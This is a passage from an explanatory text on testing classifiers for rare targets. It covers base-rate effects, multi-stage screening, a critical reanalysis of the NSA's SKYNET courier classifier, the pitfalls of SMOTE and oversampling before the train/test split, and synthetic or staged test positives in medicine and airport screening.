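Hidden positives matter more at strict thresholds. Suppose the classifier flags the 18 known positives and only ten other people. If six of those ten are undiscovered targets, precision is 86% instead of 64%, and the actual false-positive rate is less than half the measured one.

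Hidden targets can also make the measured sensitivity too high. Suppose the classifier flags 18 of the 20 known targets but only nine of 30 hidden targets who do not resemble them. Its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but its sensitivity for all 50 targets would be 54%. Training may have contributed to this gap, because the algorithm learned to treat all 30 hidden targets as negatives. The organisation could not discover the problem from its existing labels.

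### Linked records and repeated passes

In the early 2000s, base rates became a standard argument against searching databases for terrorists. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was running a programme called Total Information Awareness, and critics calculated how many innocent people such a system might flag. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, quote a *Scientific American* editorial that assumed 1,000 terrorists in the United States and a system that was right 99% of the time. On those assumptions, the system would miss ten terrorists and flag 2.8 million innocent people.

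They also quote the Association for Computing Machinery, which calculated that monthly screening with 99.9% accuracy could wrongly identify three million citizens a year. Jensen and colleagues object that this assumes the errors fall mostly on different people each month. A classifier would probably flag many of the same people each time, so the estimate could be up to ten times too high.

Their main objection is that these calculations assume an unrealistically simple system. It treats each person's record as independent of everyone else's, gives only a yes or no, and goes through the data once. They simulated an alternative:

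1. Create 1,000 clusters of five people, each cluster with a 2% chance of being positive. Everyone in a cluster has the same label.
2. Give each person four links to other people. Each link has a 50% chance of staying inside the cluster.
3. Draw a score for each person from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for negatives and 1.5 for positives.
4. Replace each score with the average of that person's score and the scores of everyone linked to them.

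A negative who gets a high score by chance will usually have neighbours with low scores, so averaging corrects the error. If a positive has a low score, the other members of the cluster raise it somewhat. The second set of scores was better than the first at every threshold.

Jensen and colleagues also tried collecting links only for the 2% of people with the highest initial scores and for the people linked to them. This version was somewhat less accurate, but it required complete records for only about 10% of the population, rather than the vast central database of everyone's records that critics had assumed such a system would need.

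The improvement in the main simulation is still far smaller than the organisation needs. At a threshold that catches half of the positives, the first scores flag 6.7% of negatives. Averaging reduces this to 2% or 3%, by a rough calculation from the simulation's settings. In a million records at the organisation's base rate, that would mean at least 20,000 false alarms for ten targets found. The simulated base rate of 2% is a thousand times the organisation's, and 200 times an estimate for terrorists in the United States that Jensen and colleagues call extremely high.

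Better links would help much more. If everyone were linked to the other four members of their cluster and nobody else, averaging five scores would lower the false-positive rate to 0.04%, or 400 false alarms in a million records. But this assumes the errors in the five scores are independent. If they had a correlation of 0.5, the rate would be 2.6%, or 26,000 false alarms.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that independence is almost certainly false in many cases, because members of a cluster have other things in common. For example, an innocent family might make frequent trips to a country that the classifier associates with terrorism. All of them would score highly, so averaging their scores would not correct the error. The method also gives almost no advantage against people who act alone, and targets could defeat it by avoiding contact with each other or creating misleading links. Jensen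 and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration and do not claim that a real system would work.

Bayes' rule still applies despite their reply. Choosing a threshold turns a ranking into a yes-or-no classifier, and the polygraph calculation had already compared two thresholds. A system that makes several passes also has an overall sensitivity and false-positive rate. The disagreement is about how low that false-positive rate can be, which only a test on real data could settle.

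In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony to the US Senate, Taipale (2007) criticised a brief from the Cato Institute. Taipale accepted that a classifier with 99.9% accuracy, applied to 300 million people of whom 3,000 were terrorists, would flag about 100 innocent people for every terrorist. But according to Taipale, real systems start with a group in which targets are more common and screen it in stages, with each stage using more data to check only the people flagged by the one before. Investigators can also follow links from the targets they find to recover some that an earlier stage missed.

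Taipale relied on evidence from Jensen and colleagues and from Senator's *Multi-Stage Classification* (2005). Taipale describes Senator's model systems as having far fewer false alarms and virtually no misses, but adds that research on real systems is still needed. Taipale also wanted flags to lead only to further investigation, not to automatic penalties. For that purpose, even the organisation's 1.8% precision could be useful, since it is nearly 900 times the base rate.

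### Whether a second stage removes the errors of the first

Suppose the organisation adds a second stage that flags 90% of positives and 1% of negatives. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, it keeps about 16 of the 18 true alarms and 10 of the 1,000 false ones, which raises precision from 1.8% to 62%.

But the 1,000 people whom the first stage flags by mistake resemble targets more than most people do. Many might be journalists and aid workers who travel often and change phones. If the second stage uses similar information, it might flag 30% of them instead of 1%, leaving 300 false alarms and a precision of 5%. Jensen and colleagues criticised the monthly screening figure because a classifier tends to repeat its errors, and the same tendency limits how many false alarms a second stage can remove.

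A later stage is most useful when it is more accurate than the first or relies on different information. For example, some programmes that screen newborns for spinal muscular atrophy, a rare inherited disease that weakens the muscles, run second and third tests on the original blood spot to rule out false alarms. Specialists then confirm the result with a new blood sample. *Systematic Review of Newborn Screening Programmes for Spinal Muscular Atrophy* reports a precision of 100% in 15 studies and between 4% and 95% in the others, though all these figures come from small numbers of cases.

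Polygraph screening had no comparable second test. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine several methods but found no serious research on doing so. It added that validating a combined test requires independent sources of information and a test sample that represents the target population.

The organisation would have to validate its second stage on people who reach that stage. Only about 500 of its 500,000 held-out negatives would, so a false-positive rate of 1% among them would be based on five false alarms. At most 18 of the 20 known positives would reach the second stage. If all 18 did and it flagged 16 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 65% to 98.6%. The overall sensitivity of the two stages would be 16 of 20, or 80%, with an interval from 56% to 94%. The simplest approach is to run held-out people through both stages and count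 the final flags, as if they came from a single classifier.

Holding out whole networks, as in leave-one-out testing, is even more important when a system follows links. Otherwise, a held-out person's links to known targets would reveal that the person is also a target.

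## A worked case: the NSA's search for terrorist couriers

In 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) were searching about 55 million phones in Pakistan for couriers working for Al Qaeda's senior leaders. They had seven confirmed examples. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two presentations about the programme, called SKYNET, and The Intercept (2015) published them. One of them, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), contains enough detail to check how the analysts tested their classifier.

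### The experiment

The analysts worked with selectors, which are identifiers such as phone numbers. Each known courier selector was a phone number paired with the identity number of a SIM card. They calculated 80 features of each phone's calls and travel, and deliberately did not trace calls to or from known suspects.

The analysts' first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and scored other phones by their closeness to this average, or centroid. To test it, they held out each courier in turn and trained on the other six, which is leave-one-out testing applied only to the positives. For negatives, they drew random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a target.

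In early tests, the equal error rate, where the miss rate and the false-positive rate are the same, was between 10% and 20%. Performance became much worse when the analysts limited the negatives to phones seen in Pakistan, never seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and not belonging to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. This was the better test because the system would have to search these phones.

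A random forest did far better than the centroid. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, it flagged 0.18% of 100,000 random phones. To get more training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers lowered the false-positive rate to 0.008%. The NSA slides give these results:

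| Training positives | Method and features | False-positive rate at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Tasked phones in top 500 | Tasked phones in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random ranking | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Seven couriers | Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | | |
| Seven couriers | Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | | |
| Seven couriers | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
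| Couriers and numbers from reports | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/rank across the held-out couriers, so a perfect score is 1. Tasked phones are those the agency had already targeted for surveillance. The last two columns come from running the classifiers on all 55 million phones, and the other results come from the test with 100,000.

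### From 100,000 phones to 55 million

A false-positive rate of 0.18% means 180 false alarms among 100,000 phones and 99,000 among 55 million. At 0.008%, the figures are eight and 4,400. The 95% interval for a count of eight runs from about 3.5 to 15.8, so the lower rate could mean from 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms across all 55 million phones.

Nobody knew how many couriers there were. If there were 100 and the classifier found half of them, about 1% of its flags would be correct at the lower false-positive rate and 0.05% at the higher one. For half of the flags to be correct at the lower rate, Pakistan would need to have had about 8,800 couriers.

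These numbers come from a threshold that the analysts used to compare methods. The slides do not show that anyone drew up a list of 99,000 or 4,400 suspects. In the results from the full population, the analysts examined the 100 and 500 highest-scoring phones. A list of 500 is nearly nine times as selective as the 0.008% threshold, so its sensitivity was probably lower than 50%.

The mean reciprocal rank gives some idea of how much lower. An average of 1/14 over seven couriers means their reciprocal ranks add up to 0.5. At least three of the couriers must have ranked ninth or better, because only eight random phones scored above the threshold. Two of those three contribute at least 1/9 each, which leaves at most 0.28 for the best-ranked courier. That courier therefore ranked fourth or lower, with at least three random phones above. Three in 100,000 equals 1,650 in 55 million, so a new courier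 who scored as well as the best of the seven would probably not have made the top 500.

The final slide gives the false-positive rate of 0.008% from the model with the extra training numbers and a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10 from the model without them. Adding the numbers had made the mean reciprocal rank worse.

### Sensitivity measured on seven phones

With seven couriers, no threshold gives a miss rate of exactly 50%, so the analysts presumably interpolated between finding three and finding four. If the classifier found four, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity is 18% to 90%. If it found three, the interval is 10% to 82%. A classifier with a nominal miss rate of 50% could therefore miss anywhere from about 10% to 90% of all couriers.

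The analysts also chose the threshold from the test couriers' scores. The false-positive rate at a 50% miss rate depends on the score of the middle courier, so a different middle courier could have changed it greatly. A confidence interval for the median score of all such couriers would have to run from the lowest of the seven scores to the highest to reach at least 95% confidence.

The slides compare four versions of the centroid and two of the random forest on the same seven phones. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the drop from 20% to 0.18%, but it could explain some of the differences between similar versions.

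All of these intervals assume seven independent couriers. The slides count pairs of phone and SIM numbers, which may not have belonged to seven different people. One slide groups phones by the similarity of their features and labels the known ones either "AQSL Remote Comms" or "AQSL Local Comms" (AQSL apparently stands for Al Qaeda senior leadership). According to the slide's title, these groups "mostly stay together", so when the analysts held out one phone, others from its group were probably still in the training data. Finding four of the seven might mean that the classifier recognised one group and missed the other.

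The extra training numbers could have caused a similar problem. Intelligence reports about couriers may well mention the seven known couriers, their other phones or their associates. If any of their phone numbers entered the training data, a held-out courier was no longer completely new to the classifier. The slides do not mention a check for this. They also do not give a count of the phones added or any evidence that the owners were couriers, and a report containing the word "courier" might include the phone number of a courier's brother.

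### Whether the classifier had already seen the negatives

A random forest can memorise its training cases. If the 100,000 test phones had also been in the training data, the forest would tend to give them low scores even if they resembled a courier's phone, and the measured false-positive rate would be too low.

The slides do not show whether the analysts tested the classifier on the same phones they had used to train it. One slide describes learning to distinguish the remaining couriers from other Pakistanis, "using 100k random selectors here", and the results table refers to "100k Test Selectors". These could be the same phones or two separate samples. If they were the same, the analysts could still have avoided the problem by scoring each phone using only the trees in the forest that had not been trained on it.

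Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes the classifier as learning from six couriers and all the normal phones, then looking for the seventh courier among those phones. This is plausible, but the slides do not confirm it. The article also quotes Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who had told Ars Technica that the assessment would be worthless "if they are using the same records" for training and testing. The slides show that the courier records were different, unless the extra numbers reintroduced some of the same ones, but it is unclear whether the same negatives were used for both.

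The analysts could easily have checked the measured rate by counting how many of the 55 million phones scored above the threshold, since almost none of those phones could have been in a training sample of 100,000. A count of about 4,400 would have supported the rate, while 40,000 would have shown that it was far too low. The results table does not include this count.

### Agreement with existing suspicion

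As a second check, the analysts counted how many of the highest-scoring phones the agency was already targeting. When the detector was trained with the extra numbers, the agency was already targeting six of the top 100 and 21 of the top 500. A random ranking would average 0.13 and 0.64. The analysts took the 21 as a sign that they were "on the right track" and hoped the result meant that the detector was performing well "in the wild".

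Chance cannot explain 21 tasked phones in the top 500, but it could explain the result for the model trained only on the seven couriers. The slides describe that result as a sevenfold improvement over random performance in the top 100. The model's top 100 contained only one tasked phone, and a random ranking would include at least one about 12% of the time.

More seriously, a tasked phone need not belong to a courier. The random baseline implies that about 0.13% of phones were tasked, or some 70,000 if it applies to all 55 million. The agency could have targeted them for many reasons. The Intercept reported that the visible part of the list included people supposedly affiliated with Al Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

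The count therefore measures how closely the classifier's selections match earlier suspicions. If analysts had targeted people partly because they travelled between certain cities, a classifier that used travel features would tend to select the same people, whether or not they were couriers. The second presentation, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015), lists searches of this kind, such as one for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore in the past month.

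The count also doesn't show who owned the other 479 phones. They might have belonged to undiscovered couriers, which would make the classifier extremely valuable, or to people who travelled for ordinary reasons, such as lorry drivers. The analysts noted that many untasked phones had "interesting travel patterns", but this isn't independent evidence that the owners were couriers, because the classifier had selected the phones for their behaviour.

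Including training examples could also have inflated the count. Phones mentioned in intelligence reports were probably more likely than others to be tasked, and a random forest usually gives high scores to the positive examples it was trained on. There is some evidence that the analysts removed the training phones before counting. The model trained on the seven couriers had only one tasked phone in its top 100. If the couriers had been included and tasked, the model would probably have ranked all seven near the top.

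### The journalist at the top of the list

The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about him in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) gives a terrorist watch-list number, labels him "member of Al-Qa'ida" and "works for Al Jazeera", and describes him as a member of the Muslim Brotherhood.

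Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once, and he told The Intercept in *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015) that a journalist's job is "to reach out to everybody". The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. Letters found in bin Laden's compound fit Zaidan's account. They discuss his plans for a documentary and the risk that someone might be tracking journalists.

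The presentation contains no evidence for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it. The watch-list number suggests that the government already suspected Zaidan before SKYNET flagged the phone. If so, the classifier's high score could have seemed to confirm that suspicion. The analysts used Zaidan as an example of what the system could find. If the denial is true, the example is a false positive, and a test that counted matches with earlier suspicions could have recorded it as a success.

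A random sample of negatives tends to miss small groups such as journalists who cover militants. If there were 100 of these journalists among the 55 million phones, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 17% chance of including at least one. The false-positive rate among them could therefore be very high even if the overall rate was very low.

### Critics and the question of drone strikes

In the 2016 Ars Technica article, Ball called the NSA's method "ridiculously optimistic". According to SC Magazine, he later described random forests as a good algorithm but considered the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate. This criticism does not depend on whether the analysts reused their negatives. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise agreed that such a small training set risked overly optimistic results.

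Other critics worried more about what happened to the people flagged. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Ars Technica suggested that many of those people may have been innocent, and *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), a commentary on a University of Milan website, repeated the concern.

The slides do not link any flagged phone to a drone strike. The second presentation includes courier models in a list with frequent SIM swapping and visits to airports, and a "human in the loop" reviews the travel reports. Popular Science pointed out that the government did not seem to treat every match as a threat. The magazine put the number of people killed by US drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below the 99,000 false alarms implied by the 0.18% rate.

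Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins of *The Guardian* also questioned whether SKYNET's output was used to choose targets. The article says the program probably did not choose targets alone and that its results were more likely one of several sources used by analysts and commanders, but that nobody outside the government can know how much weight they carried. Human review, like any second stage, works best with information independent of the first stage. A reviewer who saw Zaidan's high score and watch-list entry might have treated them as two separate reasons for suspicion.

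### Too few examples, and too varied

Six years before the NSA presentation, Jeff Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this kind of search could not work. They supported following links from known suspects, but not searching a population for people who match a statistical pattern.

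Jonas and Harper noted that marketers can learn from millions of customers, and card companies from many thousands of frauds a year. The United States had few terrorist attempts each year and only one or two major incidents every few years, each planned and carried out differently. They concluded that an algorithm had no meaningful pattern to learn, and that searching without one would flood investigators with false positives. They allowed an exception for data already known to contain a high proportion of terrorists.

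Jonas and Harper also discussed an apparent success. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, produced a list of the 1,200 people who seemed to pose the greatest threat, which included five of the 19 hijackers. That is far better than chance, but Asher made the list when the attackers and their methods were already known. They therefore considered it an example of how deceptive hindsight can be. Asher had tested his method on cases that may have shaped it.

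In *How to Not Catch Terrorists* (2007), the security expert Bruce Schneier used card fraud to explain when data mining does work. He listed three conditions: the target must be reasonably common, it must have a well-defined profile, and false alarms must have minor consequences. About 1% of US cards were stolen and used fraudulently each year, and many thieves behaved alike, for example by buying luxury goods that are easy to resell. A false alarm led only to a phone call to the cardholder.

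Schneier imagined one real terrorist plot among a billion possible ones and a false-positive rate of 1%. Investigators would face ten million false alarms a year, or about 27,000 a day. (The article gives 270,000 a day, which does not match its annual total.) Taipale's reply about searching in stages applies to this calculation, but not to the point about the shortage of examples.

The NSA case strongly supports the claim that there were too few examples. With only seven known couriers, the agency could not tell whether the classifier would find most of the others or hardly any. The case gives less support to the claim that terrorists are too varied to have a pattern. Couriers make repeated journeys and take similar precautions, whereas Jonas and Harper were mainly discussing attacks. The known couriers' phones also resembled one another enough for the random forest to rank about half of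 them above 99.8% of random phones, if the measured false-positive rate is right. But these were couriers the agency had already identified, and others may have behaved differently.

Whether thousands of false alarms make such a system useless depends on how its scores are used. Harper (2007), in *Testimony of Jim Harper*, told the US Senate that a marketing model "works" even if it is wrong 95% of the time, because a mistake may cost only 50 cents. If an analyst spends a few minutes on each of the top 500 phones and discards most of them, the errors may be tolerable. An error does much more harm if a high score leads to surveillance, a place on a watch list or a missile strike.

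## Synthetic and staged positives

The NSA analysts had seven couriers as positive examples and tried to add more from phone numbers in intelligence reports. A developer without such reports can make positives instead. A synthetic positive is an example that an algorithm computes from real ones or that a simulator produces. A staged positive is one that people act out or plant, such as a dummy bomb in a suitcase.

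The risk of using artificial positives depends on whether they go into training, testing or both. If they go only into training, bad ones will produce a worse classifier, but a test on real positives will still measure it fairly. If they go only into the test, the classifier can learn from all 20 real positives, but the test measures its sensitivity to artificial targets. If they go into both, the classifier can score well by recognising quirks of the generator, and the test has no real positives to reveal this.

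### SMOTE places new positives between old ones

The simplest way to get more training positives is to copy the existing ones. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, found that copying made decision trees draw small, tight regions around the known positives, which is a form of overfitting. Their alternative, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, works like this:

1. Take a real positive, xᵢ.
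2. Find its five nearest neighbours among the other real positives, and pick one of them at random, xⱼ.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1, and calculate the new positive:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Suppose one target used six phones last year and made four trips a month, and a neighbouring target used four phones and made three trips. The two points are (6, 4) and (4, 3), and the difference between them is (−2, −1). The new positive is (5, 3.5) if λ is 0.5, and (5.8, 3.9) if λ is 0.1. A training algorithm can still learn from the second point, even though a real target can't use 5.8 phones.

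Each of the organisation's 20 targets has five neighbours, so the synthetic positives all lie on at most 100 line segments, however many the organisation generates. They add no information about targets unlike the known ones. If two neighbours belong to different networks, a point halfway between them may not resemble any real target.

Chawla and colleagues compared discarding negatives with and without SMOTE. On a mammography dataset with 260 positives, SMOTE raised the AUC of decision trees from 0.926 to at most 0.933. It gave almost no improvement on the dataset closest in size to the organisation's, a set of satellite images with 41 oil slicks. There, the AUC was 0.852 without SMOTE and between 0.816 and 0.854 with it, depending on the number of synthetic positives.

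Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed the evidence since then and ran their own benchmark. SMOTE beat training on the original data in 83.5% of comparisons by the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold, but in only 49.7% by AUC. This suggests that SMOTE mainly makes a classifier flag more cases, without ranking them better. With random forests, tuning the threshold raised the geometric mean more than SMOTE did. They also discuss an older benchmark of 104 datasets, which found a higher average AUC with SMOTE (for decision trees, 0.881 with it and 0.812 without) but left out the strongest methods.

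### What rebalancing does to predicted risks

Developers often generate enough synthetic positives to match the number of negatives, which raises the base rate the classifier learns. As the discussion of leave-one-out showed, a classifier's predicted odds scale with its training odds. Balancing the classes sets the training odds to 1, so the predicted odds are too high by a factor equal to the ratio of negatives to positives in the original data.

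van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, demonstrated this with ovarian tumours. Their training data covered 2,695 women, 518 of whom had a malignant tumour, so there were 4.2 negatives for each positive. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on data balanced in three ways: with SMOTE, by copying positives and by discarding negatives. On 674 other women, the balanced models overestimated the odds of cancer by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5, while the original models were about right on average. The AUC was 0.79 or 0.80 in every case.

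At the default threshold of 50%, the original model flagged 31% of the cancers, with a false-positive rate of 4%. The models trained on balanced data flagged about 70% to 75%, with a false-positive rate of about 25%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results without balancing by lowering the original model's threshold to 19.2%, the base rate in the training data.

The distortion grows as the target gets rarer. In simulations with a base rate of 1%, the balanced models typically overestimated the odds by a factor of at least 90. In the running example the factor would be 49,999, so a person with a one in 50,000 chance of being a target would get a predicted probability of 50%. This does no harm if the organisation uses only the ranking, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number leaves the order unchanged, but it would mislead an investigator who reads the score as a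 probability. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues corrected the average prediction with a simple adjustment, but the predictions of models trained on SMOTE data were still too extreme.

Their models were all forms of logistic regression. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models, including random forests and neural networks, on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. SMOTE lowered the AUC by about 0.01, and all three balancing methods made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

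### Oversampling before the split

Generating synthetic positives before splitting the data invalidates the test, whereas a developer can still fairly test a badly calibrated classifier.

Suppose the organisation uses SMOTE to turn its 20 positives into 1,000 and then runs five-fold cross-validation. Each fold contains about 200 positives, of which only about four are real. SMOTE created 49 synthetic positives starting from each of those four people's records, and about 39 of the 49 are in the training folds, so the classifier has already learned from near-copies of the people it is supposed to find. The synthetic positives in the test fold are no better as tests, because most of them lie between real people in the training data.

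Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed that applying SMOTE before splitting the data can produce an excellent result even when the data contain no information. They generated 10,000 random points and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so the true AUC of any classifier was 0.5. The measured AUC was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split and 0.95 when they applied it before.

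They had noticed a run of near-perfect results in studies of preterm birth. The studies all used the same public collection of electrohysterograms, which are recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, from 300 pregnancies. Only 38 of these ended in a preterm birth. Vandewiele and colleagues suspected that 11 of the studies had oversampled before splitting, so they rebuilt each one and ran it both ways. Seven of the studies had reported an AUC (ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that generates more points where positives are surrounded by negatives):

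| Method | Reported AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before split | Rebuilt, oversampling after split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
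| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Random forest, ADASYN (reported for early recordings) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The other four studies had reported accuracies of 83% to 97% on data where predicting a full-term birth for everyone is 87% accurate. After correction, their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.57.

The evidence against the original studies is indirect, because Vandewiele and colleagues had to reconstruct the methods from published descriptions. But they filled the gaps in those descriptions as favourably as they could, and only oversampling before the split came close to reproducing the reported results. They also point out that correct oversampling improved every AUC. That is weaker evidence, because the improved AUCs were still not far from chance and, with 38 preterm births, each has a standard error of about 0.05.

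Readers can sometimes catch this error without rebuilding anything. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes ways to check whether a study's published scores could have come from its stated data, and applies them to the same preterm-birth studies. For example, if a classifier is tested once on each of 38 positives, it must flag a whole number of them, so its sensitivity before rounding must be a multiple of 1/38.

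Oversampling before splitting is still a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues examined 110 applications of SMOTE from many fields and found that 46 had made it, while another 23 did not report the order. After weighting, the 46 represent an estimated 37% of all applications. Developers can easily avoid the mistake by splitting first and generating synthetic positives separately within each training set. With five folds, the organisation would generate them from 16 real positives at a time.

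### Training on simulated patients and testing on real ones

Real positives used by SMOTE can no longer serve as test cases. A simulator based on other knowledge avoids this problem. For example, doctors may have seen very few patients with a rare genetic disease but still know which gene causes it and which symptoms to expect. Developers can use databases of this knowledge to create artificial patients for training and keep every real patient for testing.

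*A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* describes a simple way to create synthetic positives. The method starts with one standard case per disease, a patient with every symptom the databases list for it. It then generates variations by replacing some symptoms with vaguer or unrelated ones, or by blending two cases.

Alsentzer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases*, used a more elaborate simulator to train SHEPHERD, a neural network that ranks a patient's candidate genes by how likely each is to be the cause. The simulator draws symptoms from the description of a disease, drops some, makes others less specific, and adds unrelated symptoms and misleading candidate genes. SHEPHERD combines these simulated patients with a knowledge graph, a network of known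 links between genes, symptoms and diseases. Alsentzer and colleagues divided the simulated patients by disease, so those used to check progress during development had different diseases from those used for training.

They tested SHEPHERD on 465 real patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose doctors could not find a diagnosis. These patients had 299 different diseases, and 83% of the diseases appeared in only one patient. An ordinary split would not have worked for those diseases, because one patient cannot be in both the training set and the test set. SHEPHERD gave the causal gene an average rank of 3.52. According to the podcast March Forward, it identified the causal gene in 40% of patients. If that means 40% of all 465, the 95% interval is roughly 35% to 45%, far narrower than any interval the organisation could get from its 20 positives.

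The average rank is hard to judge without the length of each patient's list, since coming fourth is much better among hundreds of genes than among five. The test also includes only patients with a known causal gene, so the result describes cases that were eventually solved. Even real patients may lack a certain diagnosis. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tested an AI system called CaBot on 72 cases from the same network. The network had diagnosed only 26 of them, and for the other 46, the reference answer was a suggestion from a review of the medical records.

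Testing on outside data is uncommon in applied work. Of the 110 SMOTE applications that Intharah and colleagues reviewed, six used data from another source for validation, and none followed new cases forward in time. Medicine was the largest field in the sample, which was not limited to rare diseases.

The organisation could copy the SHEPHERD design if it knew how targets behave from a source other than its 20 positives, such as captured instructions to couriers. It could then simulate several thousand couriers for training and test on all 20 real ones. If investigators had worked out the expected behaviour by studying those 20 people, the test would not be independent. Tests of rare-disease classifiers carry a milder form of this risk, because the disease descriptions in databases come from published patients, some of whom might also appear in a test set.

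### Synthetic test data

The opposite approach is to train on real positives and test on synthetic ones. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), by van Breugel and colleagues, proposes fitting a generative model to the real test data and testing the classifier on a much larger synthetic set produced by that model. This is meant to measure performance in groups with few real test cases, or in a population that differs from the original in a known way. They found that the estimates were accurate even though the generative model was trained on the same small test set.

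To see what such a generator has to get right, let R be the set of all records that the classifier flags. The real sensitivity is the share of real positives that fall in R, and the measured sensitivity is the share of synthetic positives that do. The test is correct if

P(synthetic positive in R) = P(real positive in R)

Every test on artificial positives depends on the transfer condition, which is that synthetic positives exceed the threshold as often as real ones do. They do not have to look realistic in every respect to meet it. A synthetic positive that convinces an expert may still be worthless if it gets wrong even one feature the classifier relies on. Because the condition depends on the classifier, synthetic positives that worked for an old classifier may not work for a new one.

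A generator fitted to a few positives cannot create information that those positives lack. Suppose the scores of ten held-out positives average 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, and the generator assumes that scores are normally distributed. It will put 90% of its synthetic positives above the threshold. A test on a million of them gives a sensitivity of 90% with a binomial interval from 89.9% to 90.1%. This interval is too narrow because it ignores that ten other real positives would have produced a different generator. With that variation included, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for counting hits among the ten. If the normal assumption is right, it reduces the standard error about as much as six extra real positives would. But the assumption is wrong if a few targets score far below the rest, and ten positives are unlikely to show this.

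Van Breugel and colleagues address the false precision by training several generators and using the spread of their results to measure uncertainty. In their experiments, the resulting intervals were reliable. But with ten positives, all the generators would learn from the same ten people, so if none of those people represented a particular type of target, every generator would miss it. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error is theoretically and practically doable* (2025) analyzes theoretically when synthetic cases improve an estimate from a small, fixed test set.

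SMOTE would be a particularly poor way to generate test positives because it places each synthetic case on the line between two real ones. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, every point on that line scores between the two real positives. A classifier that flags both real positives will therefore flag every synthetic case between them, so the extra test cases cannot reveal a new kind of miss.

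Using the same generator for both training and test data is even riskier. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) explains that this biases the estimate, because the test measures performance on the generator's approximation of the real data. It recommends reducing the bias by testing on synthetic data from other, separately trained generators. Those generators still learn from the same real data, so any errors they share will remain.

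### Threat images in airport X-rays

Airport security has used staged positives for decades because real bombs in luggage are too rare to show whether screeners would notice one. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional images of guns and other threats into the X-ray pictures screeners see during normal shifts and records how they respond.

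*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback screeners receive. The software displays a message when they detect a projected image or fail to react to one in time. If a screener raises an alarm when the software has projected nothing, it tells them so, and they have to consider whether the bag contains a real threat.

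In cabin baggage screening, software adds a threat to an X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, so only the threat is artificial. Screeners do not know when a test is coming. The software can produce as many tests as an airport wants, and researchers have suggested about 100 per screener. If a screener spots 90 of 100 threats, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is 82% to 95%.

That interval is for projected threats. Someone smuggling a real bomb would try to hide it, whereas the software places the image at random. Screeners might also come to recognise images they have seen before. Both would make the measured sensitivity too high. People also tend to miss very rare targets more often, and frequent tests make threats seem less rare. This probably improves detection of real threats too, so it does not necessarily violate the transfer condition, but the result would not apply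 to an airport that had switched the system off.

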